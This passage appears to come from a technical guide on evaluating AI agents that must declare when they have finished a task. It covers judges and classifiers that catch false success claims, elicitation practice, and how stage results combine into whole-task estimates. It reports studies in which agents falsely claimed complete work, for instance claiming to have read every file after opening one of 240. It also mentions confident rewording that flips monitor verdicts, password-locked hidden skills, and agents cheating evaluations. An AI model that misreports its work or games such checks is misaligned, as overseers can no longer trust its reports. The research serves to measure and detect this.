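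Simple statistical classifiers did much better. Advani trained them on runs with known outcomes, using short word patterns from the customer-service transcripts and sequences of calls from AppWorld. On tasks outside the training data, they scored about 83 percent for customer service and about 95 percent for AppWorld. If people could inspect only a tenth of the customer-service runs, the classifier's picks would include 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge, though half of the classifier's picks would be false alarms.

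An evaluator should not give such a classifier to the agent as a neutral reviewer, because the classifier has learned from the results of the hidden test. It also responds to style. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident tone, roughly 20 to 25 percent of the verdicts changed, for both classifiers and judges. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored 70 percent at most. In a stage trial the completion test already shows which claims are false, so these classifiers are more useful for monitoring agents in real work, where there is no hidden test.

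Reviewers of computer code were too optimistic as well. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a reviewer built on the same model to estimate the chance that each solution was correct. The last two columns show how often a reviewer rated a working solution above a broken one, where guessing would give 50 percent:

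| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Ordinary review | Told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Telling reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident. They gave 45 percent of broken solutions at least a 70 percent chance of success, down from 72 percent. One broken solution was a plausible one-line fix that added a field to a search result. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the code further, noticed that a later step would drop the field, and gave it 25 percent.

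Lower estimates aren't necessarily better informed, however. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about 11 points for working solutions and 12 for broken ones, so it became more pessimistic without getting better at telling the two apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for broken solutions, but with only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

Using a different model as the reviewer does not reliably fix overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues found it in every combination of models, although GPT-5.2-Codex favoured its own solutions by 23 points and Gemini favoured GPT's over its own by 19. A vote among models may not help either. When the three models predicted success or failure before any work began, they agreed on 87 percent of the tasks and were right in only 13 percent of those cases.

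These reviewers could read the code but not run it, because Kaddour and colleagues didn't want them to see test results. The study therefore doesn't show what a reviewer with its own command line could do. Advani's judges, who only read transcripts, couldn't run code either.

In navigation, some reviewers can gather new evidence. The image checks in *LADDER*, for example, prevented most premature moves to the next subgoal. *HarnessVLN* (Chen, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model can request a stop but not carry it out. The scaffold first has the same model confirm from camera images that it has found the target or reached the end of the route. It then checks the distance, accepting a depth reading of up to 2.5 metres. If there is no reliable reading, the place that the agent has marked on its map as its target must be within 1 metre. None of these checks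 uses the simulator's record of where the goal is.

In one run, the agent was searching for a picture and asked to stop at step 216. According to its map, it was 0.4 metres from the target, but the depth reading was 4.65 metres, so the scaffold refused. The agent kept searching, passed the check at step 429 and ended 0.13 metres from the goal.

In another run, the agent had to go down some stairs and enter the room on the left. The check passed because the agent was just under 1 metre from the target it had chosen, but that target was in the wrong place and the real goal was 6.48 metres away. A third run failed because the check was too lenient. The agent stopped with a depth reading of 1.2 metres, within the check's 2.5-metre limit, but it was 2.15 metres from the goal and the benchmark allowed only 1 metre. Wang and colleagues found the same two errors in software agents, where a check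 tested the wrong target or was weaker than the verifier.

The stop check made little difference. It raised success from 56 to 58 percent on 100 routes and from 53 to 55 percent on 100 object searches. Two extra successes in each set could easily be chance. The oracle success rate also rose, by 1 point on the routes and 3 on the searches, so the share of runs that reached the goal without ending there hardly changed. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from making the agent continue, as the perfect stop signal did for AlphaNav.

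### A coding product that uses a separate judge

Developers of commercial agents have also started to take the final decision away from the model that does the work. Anthropic's Claude Code has a command named /goal with which a user sets a condition such as "all tests pass". Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains how it works. Each time the agent finishes a turn, the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a separate model, by default the small and fast Haiku when the user connects through Anthropic's own service. This model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

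- "Not yet met" makes the agent start another turn, with the reason as guidance.
- "Met" ends the work and records the goal as achieved.
- "Impossible" ends the work and records a failure.

The judge does not call tools, so it can evaluate only what the agent has put in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose a condition that the agent's output can show has been met, and to state how the agent should prove this, for instance by running a named test command.

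The judge in this product is a second model without privileged access. In stage 2 of the web service, the agent might request the start page from its own machine and get the correct page. A judge that read this output could decide that the service answers requests, although no other machine can connect. The user could prevent this mistake by writing "prove it with a request from another machine" in the condition. Because the wording of the condition can reveal as much as a partial check, an evaluator who tests this product must write the condition as an ordinary user would, without using details from the completion test.

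In a self-declared trial, a verdict of "met" counts as a declaration of success and "impossible" counts as giving up. Each verdict reflects both the agent and the judge, so the evaluator should also record what the agent itself claimed, since the judge may have corrected that claim or introduced a new error.

The same product can include tools that fall elsewhere on the scale. A "Stop hook" also runs when the agent finishes a turn, and it can use the user's own script to decide whether work continues. The script is a partial check if it runs tests the user already has, but it would restore oracle termination if an evaluator put the hidden completion test in it.

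Other companies leave more of this to the user. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that OpenAI let the working model decide when it was done but allowed users to add evaluators. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and Google's Agent Development Kit supported independent judges, but developers had to set them up.

### Choosing and testing a tool

The evaluator should give the agent the checking tools it would have in the use being assessed. If a company would run the agent with /goal and an existing set of tests, the trial should include both. The evaluator shouldn't tell the agent whether outsiders can reach its service if nobody would tell it that in actual use.

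The source of the information matters, not how complete it is. Some real tasks give a definite answer by themselves, such as whether a program compiles. An agent that uses such an answer is relying on ordinary observation, even if the answer exactly matches the completion test. A verdict that exists only because someone is running an evaluation is not ordinary observation, however little it reveals.

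The harness should log every call to the tool, including the state of the machine at that moment, the tool's response and what the agent did next. Comparing these records with the hidden log shows how often a reviewer approved unfinished work or rejected finished work. The records also show when an agent is guessing at what will be approved, by changing one setting, calling the reviewer, then changing another and calling again. A reviewer that is easily persuaded may approve one of these guesses.

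Finally, the evaluator should run trials with and without the tool, using the same random assignment as for the oracle arm. These invented results are for 100 trials in each group:

| | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Attained | 50 | 56 |
| Verified completions | 30 | 42 |
| Recognition rate | 60% | 75% |
| False claims | 30 | 14 |

The reviewer adds 12 verified completions, about 8 of them from the higher recognition rate. The other 4 or so come from the agent attaining the milestone six more times, perhaps because a rejected claim made it keep working. This estimate applies the old recognition rate of 60 percent to those six trials.

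Either effect can appear without the other. In Chen and colleagues' feedback experiment with VIGIL, information about blocked movements helped most models complete more tasks but did not reliably improve their reports. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which examines whether agents can report their progress during a task, found that the design of reporting and stopping rules also changes task outcomes. Both groups should therefore use the same declaration form, and a reviewer's rejections should take up the agent's turns as they would in real use.

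## Making the trial fair to what the model can do

An agent can have every checking tool it needs and still make a wrong declaration, or none at all. Suppose four trials of stage 2 in the web-service example end without a verified completion:

- The agent requests the start page from the second machine, receives it and mistakes it for an error page.
- The agent has a login on the second machine but never uses it, and reports success while the service is unreachable.
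- The agent repairs the service, writes "ready for the next step" in ordinary text and waits, because it has not understood that only the flag counts.
- The agent repairs the service and sees the correct page, but keeps adjusting the configuration until its budget runs out, as it does on most tasks.

Of the four failures, only the misread page plainly shows a limit of ability. Clearer instructions or a little training might prevent the other three, so they can't be used to argue that the model is incapable of the task. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could fix them too. But an evaluator who wants to predict how an existing product will behave should count all four.

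Refusals can also be mistaken for inability. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined all three code reviews because of its security safeguards, which left only 40 of its 100 planned runs to judge.

### Failures that modest effort would fix

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous capabilities, addressed this problem in guidelines from March 2024. They concern elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and practice that an evaluator supplies so that a test shows what the model can do. METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could achieve with a moderate amount of elicitation, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work first. It therefore sorted failures by how easily someone could fix them:

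- Spurious failures reveal little about ability. A small amount of training data, a better scaffold or a bug fix would remove them on almost any task. For example, the agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, waits for approval or gets a simple format wrong.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. METR's examples include poor calibration, where the agent's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, and losing track of the goal.
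- Tradeoffs have a fix that would cause trouble elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less could make it careless on other tasks.

The evaluator first improves the agent on a development set of tasks, then measures it on a separate test set. If a spurious failure appears in the test set, the evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the error and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures count toward the score if the evaluator has already tried to fix similar failures on the development set.

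Counting a run as a success when the agent reached the milestone but didn't declare it would defeat the purpose of a self-declared trial. An evaluator who does this every time ends up reporting the attained rate, which is the score under oracle termination. Fixing the cause of the missed declaration and rerunning the trial keeps the declaration as part of the test.

According to METR, a spurious habit also occurs repeatedly and mostly in the same direction, and an attentive person without special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it. An agent that nearly always declares milestones complete too early may therefore have a correctable habit, while one that declares them too early as often as too late may be unable to tell when it has finished.

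METR called these recommendations informed guesses, because it had not tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as described. Its *Autonomy Evals Guide* adds that correcting failures at test time takes a lot of labour, and that misclassified failures can make the estimate of a model's capabilities too high or too low.

### Later guidance

According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research has found that elicitation can improve results by an amount comparable to using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. The protocol's checklist includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot, keeping test data out of the tuning and fixing egregious failures. Researchers also report the techniques that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them.

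An evaluator can test an elicitation method on a model with a known hidden skill. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, uses models trained to show a skill only when given a password. If a method fails to bring out that skill without the password, it might also miss a skill that nobody knows about.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sought comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for testing language models and agents, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In separate advice on agents that cheat in evaluations, CAISI recommends stating clear rules in the task prompt and standardizing expectations about what agents may use. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it.

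METR's 2024 method relies heavily on judging failed runs afterwards. The newer guidance puts more weight on decisions evaluators make before the test and disclose afterwards. The newer approach suits self-declared trials because almost any missed success can be excused in hindsight.

Guidance on evaluating agents is still scattered, however. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes agent evaluations because they raise additional questions about reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes. It refers readers to other documents, including CAISI's draft and an example protocol from METR.

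### Choices to settle before the first trial

The finish condition needs the most care. If it says only "The service works", the agent has to guess whether loading the page on its own machine is enough. A clearer condition is "Other machines can load the start page, and it stays available for at least a minute", which specifies what must be true without explaining how to check it. If the completion test includes a requirement the agent had no way to know about, the agent may falsely declare the milestone complete only because it lacked that information.

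*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) shows how much instructions can matter. The researchers gave coding agents four scientific tasks, each associated with a specialized model, and varied five settings. On the three tasks where the specialized model was the better choice, the information supplied had the largest effect. The difference between the best and worst information levels was 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between repeated runs. A full recipe also helped agents predict their own scores more accurately. But a recipe explains how to do the work, which is far more than a finish condition should reveal.

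The evaluator must also decide whether the agent can see its remaining budget. METR suggests showing it to agents that submit without checking. A visible budget could help an agent leave time for its declaration, as long as the budget is large enough that the agent can't use it to guess when the work should be finished. METR's 2024 protocol calls for a computing budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the same task.

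More time doesn't necessarily produce better declarations. When Wiedmann and colleagues extended the time limit, agents built on small and medium-sized models submitted answers more often, but the average quality fell. Agents built on the largest model improved on both measures.

If a false claim costs nothing, an agent has no reason to admit that it is unsure. Suppose a verified completion earns 1 point, a false claim loses L points and giving up earns 0. An agent that can do no more work, and puts the chance that the milestone is met at p, maximizes its expected score by claiming success when:

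p > L / (1 + L)

If a correct claim earns 1 point and no claim earns 0, the penalty for a false claim determines how confident an agent should be before it declares a milestone complete. With no penalty, it should claim success at any chance above zero. With a penalty of 1 point, it should require a chance above 50 percent, and with a penalty of 4 points, above 80 percent. Real agents may not follow this rule, but if the evaluator doesn't state the penalty, each model may act on a different assumed penalty. The instructions should therefore state the same penalty for every model.

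Practice trials can teach the agent how to use the flag and how false claims are penalized. They should use different milestones from the test and include some trials that end with the agent admitting failure, since an agent that practises only on successes may learn to always claim success. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test as a warning that the agent has become too specialized in the development tasks.

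Wiedmann and colleagues found that reminding agents to recheck their work did little. Their mildest prompt asked the agent to verify its answer. A stronger one also required it to predict its score and give evidence, and the strongest added that it should not submit unless the evidence was convincing. Among agents built on two medium-sized models, the share that checked their answers against some reference rose only from 19 percent without a reminder to 22 percent with the strongest one. About three quarters checked only the format. The share that checked against a reference roughly tripled when the agents had a tool that scored their work, although some of that increase came from counting calls to the tool as checks.

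This makes it risky to assume that a modest fix exists for an agent that submits unchecked work. METR's guidelines also allow for retraining, which Wiedmann and colleagues didn't try. The evaluator should test the proposed fix on the development set before deciding that the failure is spurious.

The evaluator needs a rule for repairing malformed declarations that doesn't depend on the result of the completion test. For example, the harness could reply once, "Unreadable declaration. Choose one of the two values," whether or not the service works. The harness should send this reply only after an attempted declaration, because sending it after ordinary text would prompt the agent to judge whether it had finished. The report should give results with and without repairs.

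Smyth and colleagues disclosed a repair of this kind. Eight of 200 runs with the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B ended without a review, some with a message that work was still under way. The researchers reran each once, and all eight produced a review. Compared with leaving those runs out, the reruns changed no overall result by more than half a percentage point. In a self-declared trial, though, stopping before the work is finished is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so the main score should keep the original outcomes.

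### One scaffold for all models or the best for each

METR's guidelines recommend that an evaluator with several agent scaffolds use the one that performs best, because a capable attacker wouldn't choose a weaker one. Smyth and colleagues tested each proprietary model in its developer's command-line product because that product includes the prompts, tools and control software that people use with the model.

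If all the models run in the same scaffold, differences in scaffolding can't explain differences between the models. Smyth and colleagues did this by running all four of their open-weight models in Claude Code. However, a scaffold can suit one model better than another, and Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models.

Settings that work for one model may also be wrong for another. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, information had the largest effect for the open-weight models, but when they repeated it with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit did. A common scaffold tuned on one model could therefore put another at a disadvantage.

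The same product can give different models different instructions. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report that Claude Code told only Claude Opus 5 not to call subagents (helper agents) unless the user had asked for them. The company that hosts the model can matter too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61 percent of the planted defects when Baidu served it and 42 percent when Novita did. Some of that difference may be chance, but it is a good reason to record the host.

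The choice of scaffold sometimes makes little difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two products with METR's default scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Code didn't outperform the default scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex didn't for GPT-5. These results cover only two models and don't show whether scaffolds affect how accurately agents declare completion.

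To argue that models are unable to do a task, an evaluator should use the best scaffold for each model, because underestimating a model is the more dangerous mistake. To rank models, the evaluator should use a common scaffold and preferably report the best-scaffold results as well. In both cases, the evaluator should choose the scaffold on development tasks, because choosing it by test results inflates the score. Suppose five scaffolds all have a true success rate of 50 percent. An evaluator who runs 20 test trials on each and reports only the highest result will, by luck, report about 63 percent on average.

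### Testing recognition separately from the work

A recognition-only probe tests the agent's judgement without requiring it to do the work. The evaluator gives the agent a machine in a prepared state and asks whether the milestone is met. Half of the states are complete and half are one step short. The agent may inspect the machine, but the harness discards any changes, so the agent can't complete the missing step and then correctly report success.

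The hidden log of earlier trials is a good source of these states. If the evaluator saved a copy of the machine after every command, the copies from just before and just after the completion test started passing form a matched pair. Before using the pair, the evaluator should check that timestamps or leftover messages don't reveal which copy is which.

Smyth and colleagues used a similar pairing to validate the defects they planted. A model that saw only the relevant files had to report each defect when it was present and not report it after they removed it. They used this check to confirm that the defects were detectable, not to score the agents.

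Smyth and colleagues also describe a mistake that a good probe should be able to expose. When they gave a model a single file with a faulty mathematical proof, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. They suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given, though they can't confirm this. An agent might likewise see a configuration file that looks almost right and describe the usual correct version instead of the actual contents.

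To analyse the probes, the evaluator needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of complete states that the agent calls complete, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unfinished states that it calls complete. Signal detection theory, a method widely used in psychology, combines them into a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime") and a measure of the threshold, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

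c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. A higher d′ means that the agent is better at telling the two kinds of state apart. A negative c means that it says "complete" readily, and a positive c means that it says so reluctantly. Here are two hypothetical agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
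|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 50% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 | 1.64 − 0 = 1.64 |
| Threshold, c | 0 | −0.82 |
| Correct answers | 80% | 72.5% |

The agents are almost equally good at telling finished work from unfinished work, but B needs much less evidence before it declares a milestone complete. If B became more cautious by moving its threshold to zero, the theory predicts a hit rate of 79 percent and a false-alarm rate of 21 percent, nearly the same as A's. An evaluator would prefer B if they looked only at hits, but A if they looked only at correct answers. Neither figure alone shows that the agents differ mainly in how much evidence they require, which training or a different penalty might change.

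This analysis assumes the agent's evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, one for each kind of state. The evaluator can check this by repeating the probes with different penalties for false claims. If the assumption holds, the hit and false alarm rates should rise or fall together while d′ stays about the same. When a rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent, z is infinite, so analysts commonly add half a success and half a failure to the counts. An agent with 20 hits out of 20 would then have a hit rate of 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6 percent.

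Changing one part of the probe at a time helps separate the causes of error:

| Likely cause | Change to the probe | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not look | Include the result of a request from the second machine | Most errors disappear |
| It can't recognize success | Include the same result | Errors remain |
| It misunderstood the reporting rule | Explain the flag with an example from another task | Wrong or missing flags become correct |
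| It claims success too readily or too reluctantly | Change the penalty for false claims | Hits and false alarms change together, but d′ stays similar |

A probe always includes a request for a judgement, so it can't detect an agent that recognizes success when asked but never announces it unprompted. Like any prepared start state, it also leaves out the agent's memory of the work.

### Skills that the agent has but doesn't use

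An agent may do well on probes and still fail to recognize its successes in full stage trials. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of gap by comparing what a model achieves with what its measured skills should allow. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal.

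In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres for a single measurement and 0.2 centimetres for the average of 16. The instructions explain that repeated measurements help.

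Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The simulation shows how well the model could do if it measured as carefully in the larger task. Goal-directedness is then:

(actual result − random result) / (simulated result − random result)

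Suppose the average tower is 15.0 centimetres tall with random choices, 17.2 in the simulation and 16.1 when the model really builds it. The model's score is (16.1 − 15.0) / (17.2 − 15.0), or 0.5, so it achieved half of the improvement that its measuring skill allowed.

All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Longer conversations didn't explain the drop in performance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained far below what its skills allowed.

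The effect depended on the step. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stacked blocks as well at the end of a larger task as when stacking was the whole task. Everitt and colleagues suggest that models may be less impatient near the end, but they didn't test this. Checking also comes near the end of a stage, so the measurement result doesn't show that agents will skip it.

These models date from 2025 or earlier and worked without scaffolds in a simple world of blocks. The method also assumes that a model tries its best on the short task. If it doesn't, the method underestimates its skill and overestimates its goal-directedness.

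An evaluator can make a similar comparison for recognition by showing the agent saved machines from its own trials and asking whether each one works. Suppose the agent recognizes 95 percent of the working machines when asked, but declared only 60 percent of them complete during the trials. Then it probably had the skill to recognize most of the successes it missed, but didn't use it. An evaluator who wants to argue that the agent is unable to do the task should assume that someone could get it to use that skill.

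### Claims that contradict the agent's own record

Smyth and colleagues studied false claims that an agent could avoid without subtle judgement. All the files fitted within each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), and each agent's own record showed which files it had opened. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proof files but reported reading them all.

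Models differed greatly in what they reported after an incomplete review:

| Model | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol made explicit false claims about equally often, but Opus 5 was eight times as likely to admit the gap. With a compulsory flag, GPT-5.6-terra could prove either much more honest than GPT-5.6-sol or just as misleading.

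The researchers also tested how instructions affect reporting. In 1,200 further runs with six models, they either required the agent to delegate part of the review to subagents or prohibited it from doing so:

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that opened every file | 43% | 68% |
| False claims of a full review, share of all runs | 34.5% | 16.3% |
| False claims, share of incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
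| False claims or unmentioned gaps, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Requiring subagents more than halved the number of false claims, mainly because more reviews were complete. When a review was still incomplete, the main agent admitted it less often. This doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent less honest. The subagents may have completed the reviews whose gaps the main agent would otherwise have admitted, leaving those with gaps it didn't notice.

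Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, but they didn't test this explanation. Because its o3 model had made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI included impossible tasks in GPT-5's training and rewarded the model for honestly admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a full review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete reviews. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a false claim is easy to fix just because the agent had the evidence to avoid it.

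## From stage results to a claim about the whole task

In the 50-trial example, the agent attained the milestone in 60 percent of trials and correctly declared success in 48 percent. Suppose a task has five stages and the agent does equally well on each. Multiplying the attained rates gives a 7.8 percent chance of finishing the whole task, while multiplying the verified completion rates gives 2.5 percent. The second figure is about a third of the first because the 80 percent recognition rate compounds over five stages.

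The agent's success rate in full runs can differ from both figures. The attained product describes an agent that is told when it has finished each stage. The verified product treats one wrong declaration as the end of the run. In a real run, nobody tells the agent when it has finished, and after a wrong declaration it starts the next stage believing that the last one is complete.

### Stages that begin with a false belief

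If an agent wrongly believes its web service is reachable, it starts work on storage without having met the stage 2 milestone. An ordinary stage 3 trial never includes this situation, because the evaluator prepares a machine on which the service is reachable.

Coding agents create such situations in everyday work. In one case from Yang, He and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings rated high or critical. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect. If the agent's next job had been to fix every finding, it could have started from an incomplete list without knowing it.

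Some of the newest models also move on too early. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, agents had to assemble a building from 37 pieces and then lock its door. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra left the door unlocked and moved on to other activities when the piece counter reached 37 of 37. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder locked the door.

A false belief lowers the chance of finishing, but not always to zero, because the agent may notice the error later and repair it. Here is a two-stage version of the 50-trial example, with an invented recovery rate of 15 percent:

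| Result of stage 1 | Share of runs | What happens next | Finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified completion | 48% | 48% complete stage 2 | 23% |
| False claim | 20% | 15% repair the error and finish | 3% |
| Missed success or plain failure | 32% | None finish | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 26% |

The attained product for the same two stages is 36 percent and the verified product is 23 percent. If each false claim had the same 15 percent chance of being corrected during the next stage, the result over five stages would be 4.0 percent, well above the five-stage verified product of 2.5 percent.

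The success rate on the whole task could also exceed the attained product. The two-stage result would be above 36 percent if more than about 65 percent of the agents that moved on after falsely declaring a milestone complete recovered and finished. Some agents that reached a milestone without declaring it might also finish in a full run, where they could spend time left over from an easy stage on a difficult one.

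An evaluator can measure the recovery rate by saving the machine's state and the agent's history whenever the agent declares a milestone complete, whether or not the declaration is true. Some later trials then start from states saved after true declarations, and others from states saved after false ones. The completion test for those trials must recheck the earlier milestones. Otherwise an agent could pass stage 3 because its notes survive a restart, even though its service is still unreachable.

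Engineers use saved states in a similar way to estimate the chance of rare failures. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes simulations that save a checkpoint whenever a run crosses the next threshold on the way to a failure. New runs start from those checkpoints, and under ideal conditions the product of the crossing rates is an unbiased estimate of the chance of failure. That method keeps only the runs that actually crossed the threshold, but a test of agents that declare their own progress also has to keep runs in which the agent wrongly declared a milestone complete.

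### How often agents recover

The closest measurement of recovery comes from Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, a benchmark of long tasks across several desktop applications. They ran six agents and collected 619 failed runs. In each run, they located the error that caused the failure, then restarted the agent at up to six points between 0 and 25 steps after the error. The agent received its earlier history but no warning that anything was wrong.

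The agents seldom noticed the errors they inherited. At its best restart point, Claude Opus 4.8 recognized a problem in 44.0 percent of runs, and the other five agents stayed below 33 percent at every restart point. Given three tries from a clean start, Kimi K3 solved 66.9 percent of the original, shorter tasks at least once, but it noticed at most 18.5 percent of its own inherited errors. An agent that does well from clean start states can therefore still do badly from the states it creates for itself.

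Noticing the error also helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6 percent of runs succeeded when the agent recognized the problem and 12.2 percent when it didn't. Agents often identified an error and then left it in place or repaired only some of its consequences. The median error took 17 steps to become visible, and 60 percent of the errors that became visible appeared only at the last step of the run, too late for the agent to act on them.

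These rates probably understate how often an agent corrects a typical false belief. Hu and colleagues used only failed runs, so they left out every run in which the agent made a mistake and corrected it. The errors they studied include misread quantities and wrong plans as well as premature claims of completion.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, avoid that selection by following 2,518 runs from the beginning. After a first mistake of any kind, 30.5 percent of runs still solved the task. The figure was 72 percent in software engineering and 19 percent in command-line work from Terminal-Bench. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test catches an error that the agent's reasoning missed. Setting up a web service also involves command-line work, but its recovery rate would depend on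 whether any later stage uses the outside connection.

### Why success at one stage affects the next

Mistakes also cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a command-line agent took a wrong step 5.3 percent of the time after a correct one, but 58.1 percent of the time after a wrong one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the product of step success rates as only a baseline, since dependence between steps can put the task's true success rate well above or below it. The paper also models a run as moving between healthy, contaminated and failed states. In this model, whether a long run survives depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs contamination.

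When stage outcomes depend on each other, the product of the stage success rates can be far too low. Suppose half of all runs adopt a method that completes any stage 90 percent of the time, and half adopt one that completes it 30 percent of the time. The average is 60 percent, so multiplying the success rates from separate trials, each begun from a human's tidy start state, would again give 7.8 percent over five stages. But a full run keeps the same method throughout. Runs with the better method finish 59 percent of the time and the others almost never finish, so the overall rate is 30 percent.

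Taking start states from the agent's own successful runs largely solves this problem, if those states include the history that carries the method forward. More of the later trials then begin with the better method, as later stages would in a full run.

### How well the product predicted full runs

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method by comparing its estimates with the results of full runs. They chose ten tasks short enough for agents to finish often. Most involved a terminal, Python code, logic or arithmetic, with two to eight milestones each. GPT-3.5 attempted four of the tasks and GPT-4o the other six. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and ran 100 trials of each milestone.

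Each stage ended when the agent submitted an intermediate answer. The agent failed the stage if its answer was wrong or it ran out of messages. Each trial of a later stage continued a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, keeping that run's text and remaining message allowance. A slow first stage therefore left fewer messages for the second, as it would in a full run.

They then graded the same full runs in two ways. Ordered grading required the correct answer at every milestone, in order, and a correct final answer. Outcome grading required only a correct final answer.

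| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Full runs, ordered grading | Full runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
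| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under ordered grading, the estimates agreed closely with the full runs, and only one task's rate fell outside the 97.5 percent interval. Under outcome grading, the rates for seven of the ten tasks fell outside it, all because the milestone estimate was too low. For two of the seven, marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, the rate was less than two points above the upper limit, a gap that chance in the 100 full runs could explain. The gaps for the scavenger hunt, food sales and freon tasks are far too large to be explained by chance.

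Ordered grading fails any run with a wrong intermediate answer, even if the agent later corrects itself. It therefore excludes recovery from the full runs as well as from the product, which makes the good agreement between them less reassuring. Outcome grading counts recovered runs as successes. On the freon task, 42 of the 100 runs failed ordered grading, but 33 of those still ended with the right answer. On the Fibonacci task, only 2 of 73 such runs did.

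Recovery explains only part of that difference. Some agents solved a milestone but forgot to submit it or submitted it in the wrong syntax, and others found a route that the evaluators hadn't expected. One agent worked in marathons per hour where the milestones assumed kilometres per hour. In another task, a milestone had twelve possible answers, so an agent that couldn't solve it still had a one in twelve chance of guessing the answer and continuing.

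The one miss under ordered grading shows how much the start states matter. In the agent-script task, only seven of the 100 first-stage trials passed, and their solutions were poor. All 100 second-stage trials continued from those seven runs, so they provided less independent information than was assumed in calculating the interval. When the second stage started from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1 to 4.3 percent. The rate in full runs was 1 percent, but that is based on a single success.

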